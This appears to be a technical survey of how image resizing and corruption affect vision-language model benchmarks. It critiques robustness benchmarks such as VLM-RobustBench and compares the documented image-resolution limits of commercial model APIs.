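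In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied resolution and corruption separately on the same three models, asking about the font, size, style and colour of printed text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash did worse on both larger and smaller versions of the images than on the originals. Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate on clean images, lost 17.3 points to blur and 10.2 to JPEG compression. Qwen3-VL-8B was the steadiest, although it is a native-resolution model and should have received the corruptions in full. However, its accuracy had little room to fall, because it was almost perfect on colour, which blur hardly affects, and averaged about 35% on the other three properties, where guessing would give 25%.

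*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) found a related pattern in deliberate attacks, where models with lower-resolution encoders held up better against weak adversarial noise. However, an attacker designs this noise, so it may not average out as random noise does.

### Earlier work on image classifiers

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) showed that the usual random cropping makes objects look larger to an image classifier in training than in testing. Briefly retraining the network at the test resolution corrected the mismatch. A ResNet-50 trained on 128-pixel images then reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet's clean photographs, and one trained at 224 pixels reached 79.8%.

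*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested classifiers at eight resolutions from 64 to 768 pixels, on several collections of difficult images. Choosing a better resolution often raised accuracy considerably on ordinary photographs of unusual or awkwardly placed objects. But on ImageNet-C, the best resolution was often the one used in training. The paper attributes this to ImageNet-C images already being cropped to 224 pixels, so enlarging them adds no information. Enlarging them also enlarges the corruption. At 448 pixels, for example, a 6-pixel blur becomes 12 pixels wide.

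ImageNet-C also exists in a 299-pixel release. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) tested the same classifiers on both releases, resizing the images to each network's training resolution. EfficientNet-L2 scored 62.6% on the smaller images and 66.6% on the larger ones. When trained with the paper's own method, it scored 76.5% and 77.8%. The larger files hold more detail, but a blur of the same width in pixels would also cover a smaller share of each image, and the scores don't show how much each difference contributed. An early version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warned that results on 32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

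### The missing experiment

It is hard to find a study that varies image size and corruption strength independently in a single multimodal model. *Res-Bench* varies only size. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that models are especially sensitive to spatial and resampling corruptions, which suggests that the combination of size and corruption matters. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) changes both, but in fixed bundles of blur, noise, JPEG compression and shrinking. If its software applies them in the order listed, the shrinking also weakens the noise added before it.

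A clean test would start with large, sharp photographs and prepare each one at several sizes and several strengths of corruption. Changing the size also changes the grid of tiles or tokens, as Lin and colleagues point out, so researchers would then enlarge every picture to the same dimensions. Half the images would be corrupted before shrinking, and the other half afterwards at the reduced strength of s/r or n/r. If the formulas hold, the two halves should give the same accuracy.

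Write A(r, s) for a model's accuracy on images shrunk by r after a corruption of strength s. The protection that shrinking seems to give is

[A(1, 0) − A(1, s)] − [A(r, 0) − A(r, s)]

A positive result means that corruption reduced accuracy less on the shrunken images. That could happen because accuracy on those images was already lower before corruption, so the comparison that matters to a user is between accuracy on corrupted images with shrinking, A(r, s), and without it, A(1, s). If A(r, s) is higher, shrinking helped more by removing corruption than it hurt by removing detail. The result would probably differ between questions about large objects and questions about small print.

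The same data would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of image preparation. For questions about large objects, accuracy at different image sizes should fall along one curve when plotted against s/r, and any gap between two models at the same s/r would have to come from something other than the amount of blur they received. Fog would serve as a control because shrinking does not weaken it. If shrunken images also seem protected from fog, that protection is not due to removing the corruption.

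## What corruption benchmarks measure

Most published figures on how multimodal models handle damaged images come from benchmarks that apply a fixed list of corruptions to the images in existing question sets. The drops in accuracy depend partly on image size and on how each model's software processed the corrupted images.

### VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is one of the broadest corruption benchmarks. It has 49 corruptions, of which 42 come in three strengths. The other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, which brings the total to 133 settings. The first version of the paper covered 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Google Gemma 3 families. The conference version covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same main drops in performance. The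 detailed figures below come from the first version and, unless stated otherwise, from the nine models that answered without first reasoning at length.

The researchers used 869 questions from MMBench, which tests general understanding of pictures, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has ten-option questions on university subjects. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the better test of vision. The table shows how many points MMBench accuracy fell under each of seven corruptions at its strongest level.

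| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Upsample", enlarging sixfold | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| "Downsample", shrinking to 15% | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

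The largest drop was 34 points, for Molmo2-8B under "upsample". Strong JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL families by less than one point. Glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, did the most harm at its mildest level, with an average loss of 8.1 points. The researchers conclude that the models handle meaning well but are fragile when spatial structure changes, and that how bad an image looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

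That second conclusion depends on what "low", "mid" and "high" mean. The researchers chose the three strengths separately for each corruption, so a comparison between mild glass blur and strong JPEG compression partly reflects how they set those levels. Another study does support the ordering. When Cheng and colleagues adjusted 18 corruptions to the same measured amount of visible change, glass blur still did far more harm than noise or fog.

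The researchers also found that a stronger level of a corruption did less harm than a weaker one in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. But these figures include differences of a single question. If a corruption has no real effect, the scores at its three levels fall in random order, and five of the six possible orders count as a reversal. On MMBench, a quarter of the strongest settings lowered the score by a point or less, so harmless corruptions could account for most of the reversals there.

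### Settings in pixels

The benchmark defines many of its corruptions in pixels, regardless of image size. Gaussian blur has a radius of 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 pixels, defocus blur has a radius of 1, 3 or 5, and motion blur has a kernel of 5, 9 or 15. Borders are 10, 30 or 60 pixels wide, and overlaid text is 24, 48 or 72 pixels high. The next table shows the strongest settings applied to two images of the same scene, assuming that the software adds the border outside the picture.

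| Setting | 400 × 300 image | 1,600 × 1,200 image |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, 15 pixels | 3.8% of the width | 0.9% of the width |
| Overlaid text, 72 pixels | 24% of the height | 6% of the height |
| Border, 60 pixels | Picture fills 55% of the new image | Picture fills 85% |

Rotation, fog and blanked-out areas affect both images equally. It is harder to tell whether elastic distortion does, because the paper lists its strength as 30, 80 or 180 but does not give the smoothing width, which also affects how far the pixels move.

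The paper doesn't report the sizes of the images either. A single score for "strong motion blur" may therefore average over questions where the blur hid the answer and questions where resizing had almost removed the blur before the image reached the encoder.

### The "upsample" result

Enlarging the images lowered every family's score by 29 to 33 points, three to six times as much as shrinking them to 15% of their width and height. This is despite the fact that shrinking discards almost 98% of an image's pixels, while enlarging removes nothing.

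The paper suggests that interpolation, which calculates new pixels between old ones, disturbs the patterns the encoder has learned to recognize in its patches. But if the software kept the whole enlarged picture, enlargement should have affected the model families very differently. Gemma 3 takes images at a fixed size, so its software would shrink the picture back and the model would receive almost the same image as before, yet it lost 32.1 points. InternVL's tiling rule depends mainly on an image's shape, which enlargement doesn't change. Qwen3-VL would receive a larger picture, but a 500-by-375 image enlarged sixfold in each dimension has 6.75 million pixels, well within the model's limit.

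Interpolation is also a weak explanation because other settings use it. For example, shrinking an image to 75% of its size recalculates every pixel by interpolation, but it is not among the five most harmful mild settings for any of the nine models.

Alternatively, "upsample" may shrink the picture by a factor of six and then enlarge it to its original size. This would leave about 17% of the original resolution along each side, slightly more than "downsample" leaves, so the two should have lowered performance by about the same amount.

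A crop fits the drop in accuracy better. If the software enlarges the picture sixfold in width and height and then crops it to its original dimensions, only 1/36 of the scene would remain in view. The next table compares the share that would remain with the drop in accuracy.

| Enlargement | Share of the scene left after a crop | Drop, Qwen3-VL | Drop, InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 44% | 2.3 | 3.8 |
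| 3 times | 11% | 13.1 | 17.6 |
| 6 times | 2.8% | 28.7 | 30.6 |

At the strongest corruption level, the models lost about two-thirds of the points they gained from seeing the picture on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, Gemma 3 lost 9.9 of the 10.8 points it gained from the picture, and Qwen3-VL-4B lost slightly more than its entire gain. These losses are consistent with most of the picture being missing. Reasoning before answering did not help, as two Qwen3-VL models that do so lost 29.5 and 30.8 points on MMBench.

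The paper's formal definition of a corruption also hints at a crop. It says each corruption turns an image of height H and width W into another of the same size, and an enlarged image could keep those dimensions only if the software cropped it or shrank it back. But the notation may just be loose, and the paper doesn't mention a crop, so the loss of content remains an inference until someone checks the code, which the researchers promise to release.

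Some of the loss could also come from a real sensitivity to enlargement. Schild and de Melo found this sensitivity to be much stronger in Qwen3-VL-8B than in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Because it varies so much between two Qwen models, it is unlikely to explain similar losses in four model families.

Whether "upsample" actually crops the image matters for the benchmark's main conclusion. The researchers call a drop of more than 10 points catastrophic and attribute 65.5% of the catastrophic results on MMBench (38 of 58) to spatial and resampling changes. The two stronger levels of "upsample" account for 18 of those 38. If these 18 are crops, they show only that models can't answer questions about things they haven't been shown, and excluding them lowers the share to 50% (20 of 40). The conference version's summary for general readers lists resizing among the mild changes that can confuse a model, and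 that claim would then need different evidence.

### Why stronger glass blur does less harm

Glass blur gives odd results for a different reason. The ImageNet-C code smooths the image, swaps pixels with random neighbours, which makes edges ragged, and then smooths the image again, which softens those edges. *VLM-RobustBench* lists only one setting for this corruption, the width of the smoothing. If the swapping distance stays the same at all three levels, a higher setting removes more of the raggedness that swapping causes.

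Treating the scrambled pixels as independent noise gives an estimate of the size of this effect. The table shows how much of that noise would remain after the final smoothing, alongside the drop in MMBench accuracy.

| Smoothing width | Scrambling left | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pixels | 64% | 7.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| 0.9 pixels | 31% | 5.6 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| 1.3 pixels | 22% | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

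The losses fall more slowly than the scrambling does, probably because the wider smoothing also removes some detail. At the mildest level, smoothing can't be the main cause of the losses. Plain Gaussian blur with a radius of 0.5 pixels is not among the five most harmful mild settings for any of the nine models, so each model lost at most 2.8 points under it, while glass blur with the same smoothing width lowered scores by 5.6 to 10.7 points.

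Results with other settings support this explanation. *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) used the five ImageNet-C levels, which also move pixels farther as severity rises. On one of its two sets of questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 58% at the mildest level of glass blur to just under 50% at the strongest. The reversal in *VLM-RobustBench* therefore probably comes from how that benchmark defines its levels rather than from a peculiarity of the models.

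Even at the mild setting, which moves pixels so little that a person hardly notices, the models gave wrong answers to many questions they had answered correctly before. Resizing is unlikely to have caused this, because heavy shrinking would have averaged most of the swapped pixels together and reduced the harm.

### Weaknesses that resizing does not explain

Flips and colour inversion are the best evidence of weaknesses in the models themselves. A flipped picture keeps all its original pixels, and resizing it gives a flipped copy of what the model would otherwise have received. Inversion replaces each pixel value v with 255 − v. Averaging the inverted pixels gives the inverse of the original average, so the resized picture also keeps the same detail. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench accuracy by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1 and mirroring them by 6.9.

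Some of these points are lost on correct answers, though, because the benchmark keeps the original answer key after altering the image. For example, mirroring a picture changes the right answer to a question about which animal is on the left, so a model that describes the mirrored picture correctly gets no credit. Inversion likewise changes the right answers to questions about colour.

Swapping the colour channels, for example red with blue, gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because it also makes the answer key wrong for many colour questions. It lowered the score by only 3.2 points, the same as removing colour altogether. Most of the loss from inversion therefore seems to have another cause, perhaps that the models saw few colour-inverted images in training. There is no similar check for the flips, and some of the questions involve text, which people also find harder to read upside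 down.

Differences between families are weaker evidence. Strong shot noise lowered the scores of Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 by more than 12 points, but those of Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 by only 5 or 6. Shrinking a picture weakens its noise, so a model with a fixed input size, such as Gemma 3, should have had an advantage on large pictures. It may have lost more because it handles noise badly, or because many of the pictures were smaller than its input size and its software enlarged them. InternVL's tiling rule can also enlarge small pictures. Comparing models within a family avoids this problem if they all prepare images in the same way, but most differences within a family are only two or three points, close to what chance could produce with 869 questions.

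Another of the benchmark's scores, mean corruption error, mostly reflects general accuracy rather than robustness. The metric comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich, but on MMBench the reference model is Gemma 3 instead of AlexNet. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best score, 62.9%, but its error rate on clean images is already 63% of Gemma 3's. For each of the other eight models, the clean error rate as a percentage of Gemma 3's is within about seven points of the published score, so ranking the models by clean error alone would give a similar order.

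### What other benchmarks disclose

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, used to enlarge ImageNet-C images to 256 by 256 pixels and then crop them to 224 by 224, although the files already measured 224 by 224. The crop removed about 23% of each image. The ranking changed when the maintainers corrected this in May 2022.

Multimodal benchmarks have more such steps to disclose because every model prepares images differently. Like *VLM-RobustBench*, three other recent benchmarks corrupt the original files, but they differ in how much they report about the other steps.

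| Benchmark | Size of the images | Size at which models receive them |
|---|---|---|
| *VLM-RobustBench* | Not given | Not given |
| TextVQA-C and GQA-C | Not given in the description of the datasets | Known, because the only model is LLaVA-1.5, with its 336-pixel input |
| BENCH-C | Not given in the description of the corruptions | Depends on the testing toolkit, VLMEvalKit |
| OCR-Robust | At least 224 × 224, unchanged by the corruption | Not given |

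Usama and colleagues made **TextVQA-C** and **GQA-C** by applying 19 ImageNet-C corruptions to the images in TextVQA and GQA, which asks about objects and their positions. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's approximate accuracy in per cent at the strongest corruption level.

| Corruption | TextVQA-C | GQA-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Glass blur | 56 | Just under 50 |
| Gaussian noise | 53 | Under 50 |
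| Zoom blur | 45 | 51 |

Surprisingly, glass blur and noise harmed reading less than object recognition. Usama and colleagues suggest that the encoder favours broad patterns over fine detail and that the model fills in damaged words from context. A simpler explanation is image size. TextVQA photographs are typically about 1,000 pixels across and GQA photographs about 500, so LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the TextVQA photographs about twice as much. This would halve the strength of any noise or blur whose scale is fixed in pixels. Zoom blur grows with the image, so it should not show the same pattern, and it harmed reading slightly more than object recognition.

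Size is probably only part of the explanation. LLaVA-1.5's standard test files for TextVQA include words that a separate program has read from each picture. Usama and colleagues may have used those files, since their clean score of 57.5% is well above the roughly 47% that the model averaged in the cropping experiments of Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues. If so, the prompt contained clean text however badly the picture was damaged.

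*Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, November 2025) introduced **BENCH-C**, which applies the same 19 corruptions to 849 questions from six existing benchmarks. The questions were chosen partly because corruption often changed the answers of three small models. Images in the original benchmarks range from ordinary web pictures to high-resolution street scenes. If the corruption strengths were set in pixels, the corruptions are stronger on smaller pictures, so the selection probably favoured those.

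Sui and colleagues found that models with higher clean accuracy tended to lose more accuracy under corruption, and suggested that these models rely on finer detail. The result is also consistent with an effect of resizing, because the two native-resolution models in the next table lost more points than the two fixed-size ones. The last column divides each model's drop by its accuracy above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

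| Model | Design | Clean accuracy | Drop in points | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native | 66.7 | 11.5 | 28% |
| Kimi-VL | Native | 63.0 | 9.6 | 25% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Fixed size | 46.5 | 4.9 | 23% |
| Gemma 3 | Fixed size | 42.8 | 6.1 | 34% |

On this measure the designs no longer differ clearly. Emu3-Chat, which had the lowest clean accuracy, lost only 4.1 points, but that was about 40% of its accuracy above chance. These shares are approximate because some questions may not have four options. The choice of toolkit adds further uncertainty, since VLMEvalKit has replaced at least one Qwen model's size limits with its own.

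OCR-Robust (Cheng and colleagues) gives the most detail about its images. It excludes images smaller than 224 by 224 pixels, keeps each image's dimensions when corrupting it, and saves the result as a PNG to avoid further compression damage.

One of the benchmark's corruptions shifts the red, green and blue channels of the image apart by 3, 4 or 5 pixels. Five pixels is 2.2% of the width of the smallest permitted image but 0.2% of the width of an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch. At the strongest level of this corruption, several models lost more than 40% of their accuracy on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Small image sizes could account for part of this loss, as with the benchmark's other results on charts and tables.

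### A fairer test

*DISTRACT* scales blur to the size of the picture. A tester could also set pixel displacement, borders and overlaid text as a share of the picture's size, and make the grains of noise larger in larger pictures.

Settings in pixels would still be useful for some benchmarks, because JPEG blocks are 8 pixels wide in a file of any size and a camera sensor adds noise to each pixel. A benchmark meant to imitate particular cameras or file formats should keep those settings but report results separately for small and large images.

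**Testers should corrupt images both before and after resizing.** Corrupting the original file tests the whole system, including any protection that shrinking provides. To test the model more directly, the tester would shrink the image to the encoder's input size and then corrupt it, using the same strength in pixels for every model. The tester would also have to check that the software doesn't resize the corrupted image again. For Qwen3-VL, this requires sides that are multiples of 32 pixels and an image size between the model's minimum and maximum. With a tiling model, the tester should corrupt the tiles and the thumbnail separately.

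**Include a clean image resized in the same way.** If a corruption changes an image's size or shape, comparing it with the original mixes several effects. For a clean picture that has gone through the same resizing and cropping,

loss from resizing = accuracy on the original − accuracy on the resized clean image

loss from corruption = accuracy on the resized clean image − accuracy on the resized corrupted image

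The two losses add up to the usual published drop. Four versions of each picture would settle the "upsample" question:

| | Whole scene | Central 1/36 of the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale | The usual clean test | Loss of content only |
| Enlarged sixfold | Enlargement only | Enlargement and loss of content |

If the models do well on both versions in the left-hand column but fail equally on both in the right-hand column, missing content caused the drop. If they fail on the enlarged whole scene, they are sensitive to enlargement itself. Glass blur needs a similar grid that varies the smoothing width and the swapping distance separately.

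For flips, crops and colour changes, people should answer the questions from the altered pictures to check that the answer key is still right. The tester could then correct the key where the answer has changed and drop questions that no longer have one. This would take little work for a benchmark of 869 questions, and it would show how much of the 10-point loss from upside-down pictures is due to the models.

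Other researchers can reproduce the corrupted inputs only if the benchmark reports the original image sizes, the order of operations, the resizing library and filter, and each model's minimum and maximum pixel counts. Recording each image's final size and number of tiles or visual tokens would also let them group the results by shrink factor and check whether a model that appears robust to noise received much noise after resizing.

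## Undisclosed resizing in commercial models

Anyone can look up the pixel limits of an open model in its settings files. For a commercial model, outsiders depend on the provider's documentation, which leaves out some preprocessing steps. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish rules that let developers calculate an image's final size, but Google publishes only token counts.

### The documented limits

As of 31 October 2026, OpenAI's image guide described three "detail" settings that developers could choose from for each image they sent to GPT-6 Astra. "Low" shrinks the image to fit a 512-pixel square. "High" covers the image with 32-pixel squares, counts each as one token, and shrinks the image if it needs more than 2,500 squares. "Original", the default, keeps the image at full size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. The service rejects an image at this setting if it needs more than 30,000 squares.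 For billing, OpenAI multiplies the token count by 1.2.

GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than that version of the guide. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, reported its release on 17 November. Published image limits for it are hard to find, so it is unclear whether it follows the same rules.

Anthropic offers no detail setting, and its limits on image size depend on the model. Anthropic's *Vision* puts Claude Fable 5.2 in a high-resolution tier with all models from Claude 4.7 onwards. The limits for this tier are 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens, with one token for each 28×28-pixel square. For other Claude models, they are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The service shrinks a larger image to the largest size that meets both limits, keeping its proportions.

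According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the token limit determines the final size of nearly all photographs and screenshots. For example, a page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is within the standard tier's limit on side length but exceeds its token limit because it needs 2,145 tokens, so the service shrinks it to 924 by 1,307.

Google's *Media resolution* lists approximate token counts per image for Gemini 4 and Gemini 3: 280 at "low", 560 at "medium", 1,120 at "high" and 2,240 at "ultra high". The default is 1,120. Google does not give the corresponding pixel dimensions, and none of the three companies' guides names the resampling filter.

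### A photographed form

Suppose a user photographs an A4 form turned sideways, so that it fills the width of a 4,000-by-3,000-pixel picture. Capital letters are then about 30 pixels high in 9-point type and about 20 in 6-point fine print. The table applies each documented rule to this photograph. Token counts leave out OpenAI's billing multiplier. The last column gives the area of the original photograph that each token represents.

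| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Tokens | 9-point capitals | 6-point capitals | Original pixels per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, original (default) | 4,000 × 3,000 | 11,750 | 30 pixels | 20 pixels | 32 × 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | About 1,830 × 1,370 | About 2,450 | 14 pixels | 9 pixels | 70 × 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 × 384 | 192 | 3.8 pixels | 2.6 pixels | 250 × 250 |
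| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2,212 × 1,659 | 4,740 | 17 pixels | 11 pixels | 51 × 51 |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,269 × 952 | 1,564 | 9.5 pixels | 6.3 pixels | 88 × 88 |
| Gemini 4, default | Not published | About 1,120 | Not known | Not known | About 104 × 104 |

If the photograph is sharp, all the known sizes except GPT-6 Astra's "low" keep the capitals taller than the 5 or 6 pixels that most current models need. At the standard Claude tier, the fine print is only slightly taller than that. At "low", even the 9-point capitals are under 4 pixels high, which is too small for GPT-6 Astra to read reliably.

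The letter height for Gemini depends on how many pixels each token covers. If each token covered a 32×32-pixel square, as in Qwen3-VL, the photograph would be about 1,240 pixels wide and the 9-point capitals would be 9 pixels high. With 48×48-pixel squares, the capitals would be 14 pixels high.

Developers have a financial reason to choose lower settings. At the prices Willison lists, sending the form to GPT-6 Astra costs about 14 cents at "original", 3 cents at "high" and a quarter of a cent at "low". Sending it to Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 4 cents.

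### How the limits have grown

The first widely available commercial multimodal models had much lower limits. GPT-4V, from 2023, cut images into 512-pixel tiles, as did GPT-4o and several later OpenAI models. The service first shrank an image to fit a 2,048-pixel square, then shrank it again if needed to bring its short side down to 768 pixels. The form would have reached GPT-4o at 1,024 by 768 pixels.

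The next table shows the default limits for several models and how they affect the form's 9-point capitals. The figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Images and vision*.

| Model | Default limit | 9-point capitals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Short side of 768 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Claude 3 (2024) | Long side of 1,568 pixels and about 1,600 tokens | About 9 pixels |
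| GPT-5.4 | Long side of 2,048 pixels and 2,500 tokens | 14 pixels |
| GPT-5.5 | Long side of 6,000 pixels and 10,000 tokens | 28 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | Long side of 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens | 17 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rejection above 30,000 tokens | 30 pixels |

Anthropic documented the Claude 3 limit in April 2024, and its guide still gave the same figures in October 2025. An earlier version of Google's *Media resolution* lists a lower default for Gemini 3 than for Gemini 2.5, at 1,120 tokens compared with about 2,048, though the Gemini 2.5 figure includes a feature called Pan & Scan. Gemini 3 may still receive as much detail if each of its tokens covers more pixels.

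Older test results partly reflect these limits. *Res-Bench* tested GPT-4o on images with long sides of up to 1,344 pixels. GPT-4o's default rule limits the long side of a page with A4 proportions to 1,086 pixels. If the tests used this default, the model would have received nearly the same image at the three largest sizes, which may be one reason its accuracy looked so steady.

### How settings change test scores

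**The detail setting can change which model scores highest.** OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* tested five models at the "low" and automatic detail settings. It used 1,730 questions from the vision part of MMMU-Pro, where the text of each question is part of the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Low | Automatic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
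| GPT-5.5 | 65.2 | 79.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.1 | 55.8 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 57.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 80.1 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5 | 78.4 | 2.9 |

GPT-5.5 narrowly beats Gemini 3.1 Pro at the automatic setting but trails it by 10 points at "low". OpenRouter ran each test once, so chance could account for some of the smaller Gemini differences. The OpenAI models lost far more at "low" than the Gemini models did, even though that setting gives GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models similar numbers of tokens.

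"Low" was not always cheaper either. GPT-5.5 used an average of 1,180 reasoning tokens per question at "low" and 730 at the automatic setting, which made "low" about 13% more expensive overall.

**A provider can change a limit without renaming the model.** In OpenAI's June 2026 guide, GPT-5.2 had a limit of 1,536 tokens per image before the billing multiplier. By October the guide listed 6,144 tokens, with the same maximum side of 2,048 pixels. The form's capitals would be 11 pixels high under the June limits and 15 under the October limits. It is unclear from either version of the guide whether OpenAI changed the service or corrected its documentation.

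The "low" setting for GPT-5.4-mini is stronger evidence that the service changed. In June it meant a 512-pixel version of the image. By October it allowed 2,048 pixels and 6,144 tokens, more than "high" allows. Under the October rule, "low" could never use fewer image tokens than the automatic setting, which follows "high" for this model. But in OpenRouter's test, "low" cost 0.08 cents per question and the automatic setting cost 0.14 cents, with no reasoning tokens in either case. If the October guide is accurate, OpenAI probably changed the setting after the test, and repeating the test under the same model name could give quite different results.

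**The access route also affects image resolution.** Replicate, a company that resells access to AI models, shrinks images to 0.5 megapixels by default before sending them to Claude Fable 5. The form would arrive at about 816 by 612 pixels, with 9-point capitals 6 pixels high. The capitals would be 12 pixels high at Replicate's highest setting, 2 megapixels, and 17 pixels high if the photograph were sent directly to Anthropic.

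File-size limits can also force testers to compress or shrink images. Anthropic's service accepts images of up to 10 megabytes, but Amazon's Bedrock service accepts only 5. Both limits apply after encoding, which makes the file about a third larger, so a 4-megabyte photograph is too large for Bedrock. With Gemini, the file format also affects the token count. A photograph of a form gets 1,120 tokens by default, while a PDF page gets 560, though Google says that higher settings rarely help the model read standard documents.

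**Rejected images can distort a comparison between settings.** OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000-by-6,000-pixel image sent to GPT-5.6. At the "original" setting, the image needs 35,344 tokens and the service rejects it. At "high", the service shrinks it to fit 2,500 tokens and the model answers. If the testing software skips rejected images, the two settings are scored on different sets of questions. If it counts them as errors, "original" scores lower for a reason unrelated to the model's vision.

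Resizing also complicates tests that ask for positions, because Claude gives them in pixels of the resized image. An object at column 2,000 of the form is at column 1,106 in the version Claude Fable 5.2 receives, so a tester who compares the answer with the original photograph would mark a correct answer wrong. Anthropic recommends using its option to reject oversized images instead of shrinking them, because a new image source or a switch of model can bring resizing back unnoticed.

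Published scores often lack the information needed to check for these effects, as do those from most of the corruption benchmarks compared earlier. A useful report on a commercial model would give the exact model version, date, access route, detail setting and number of image tokens billed. Many unannounced changes would show up in the token count, because a shrunken image usually uses fewer tokens.

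### Traces of hidden preprocessing in the answers

Outsiders can also infer some of a model's preprocessing from its mistakes. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) drew six-by-six grids and filled each cell at random with one of eight colours. They asked models how many cells the grid had along each side, and repeated the test with about 40 cell sizes.

Suppose an encoder uses 14-pixel patches. If the cells are 28 pixels wide, each cell contains exactly four patches, and every patch is one plain colour because the borders between cells fall between patches. If the cells are 30 pixels wide, many patches straddle a border, and the edges inside them help the model count. Accuracy should therefore drop whenever the cell width is a multiple of the patch width, and the spacing of the drops gives the patch width.

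People can see the grids equally clearly at either size. Preprocessing also loses no information from the aligned grid, because the patch colours are enough to reconstruct it exactly. The failure comes from the model, but it depends on how the image lines up with the patches.

| Model | Image size | Patch width found | Comparison with published information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Varies with the input | 14 pixels | Matches the model's settings |
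| Qwen3-VL-30B | Varies with the input | 16 pixels | Matches the model's settings |
| Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 | Varies with the input | 14 pixels | Half of Anthropic's 28-pixel token squares |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Varies with the input | 16 pixels | Half of OpenAI's 32-pixel token squares |
| GPT-4o, low detail | Fixed at 512 × 512 | 16 pixels | Image size matches OpenAI's documentation |

The Claude and GPT-4.1-mini results suggest that these models merge each two-by-two block of patches into one token, as the Qwen models do. That would explain why the patch width is half the documented width of a token.

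GPT-4o needed extra steps. Its accuracy showed no regular drops at first, as one would expect from a fixed-size model. If the software always resizes the grid to 512 pixels, each of the six cells is about 85 pixels wide, whatever its original size. Hu and colleagues therefore placed the grid in the top-left corner of a larger black canvas. If the canvas is L pixels wide, the model's input is S pixels wide and its patches are P pixels wide, the drops should be spaced

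T = P × L / S

pixels apart. With a 448-pixel canvas, the spacing was 14 pixels, so S/P = 448/14 = 32. This predicts spacings of 15, 16 and 17 pixels for canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and the results matched.

The ratio alone fits several combinations, such as a 448-pixel input with 14-pixel patches or a 512-pixel input with 16-pixel patches. To choose between them, the researchers resized each image to a candidate size before sending it. Resizing to the size the model already uses should change the answer least often. In 429 cases, only one of the 448-pixel and 512-pixel copies gave the same answer as the original image, and in 320 of those it was the 512-pixel copy. The 512-pixel size also clearly beat 480 and 544, while comparisons among the other sizes were nearly even.

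The evidence for the patch widths is strong in most cases. The main experiments used 1,200 images for each cell size. For Claude 3.7, the researchers tested every spacing from 8 to 27 pixels and shuffled the accuracy figures to see how often chance produced equally large drops. A spacing of 14 stood out most, but 21 was also significant, probably because every second multiple of 21 is a multiple of 14. GPT-4.1-mini showed the same pattern with five-by-five and seven-by-seven grids. Qwen2.5-VL's drops were wider and less regular, so its result would be less convincing without the published settings.

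The method assumes that the software doesn't crop the image, and it may give no result if a service chooses crops or sizes based on the image's content. It also hasn't yet filled the main gap in the documentation, which concerns Google's models, because Hu and colleagues tested commercial models only from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The grids used to find Claude's patch width were at most about 500 pixels across, too small for the service to shrink them. Vohra and Xu's reading tests included images large enough to be shrunk, and the results on the largest ones closely matched the difference in image size between the two Claude tiers implied by Anthropic's documentation.

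## Cropping, zooming and choosing a resolution for each question

A model that receives a single resized copy of a photograph has to use it to answer every question about the photograph. A small copy takes less compute to process, but it may show that a woman is holding something without showing what it is. A zooming system lets the model get more pixels from the original file for the part of the picture relevant to the question.

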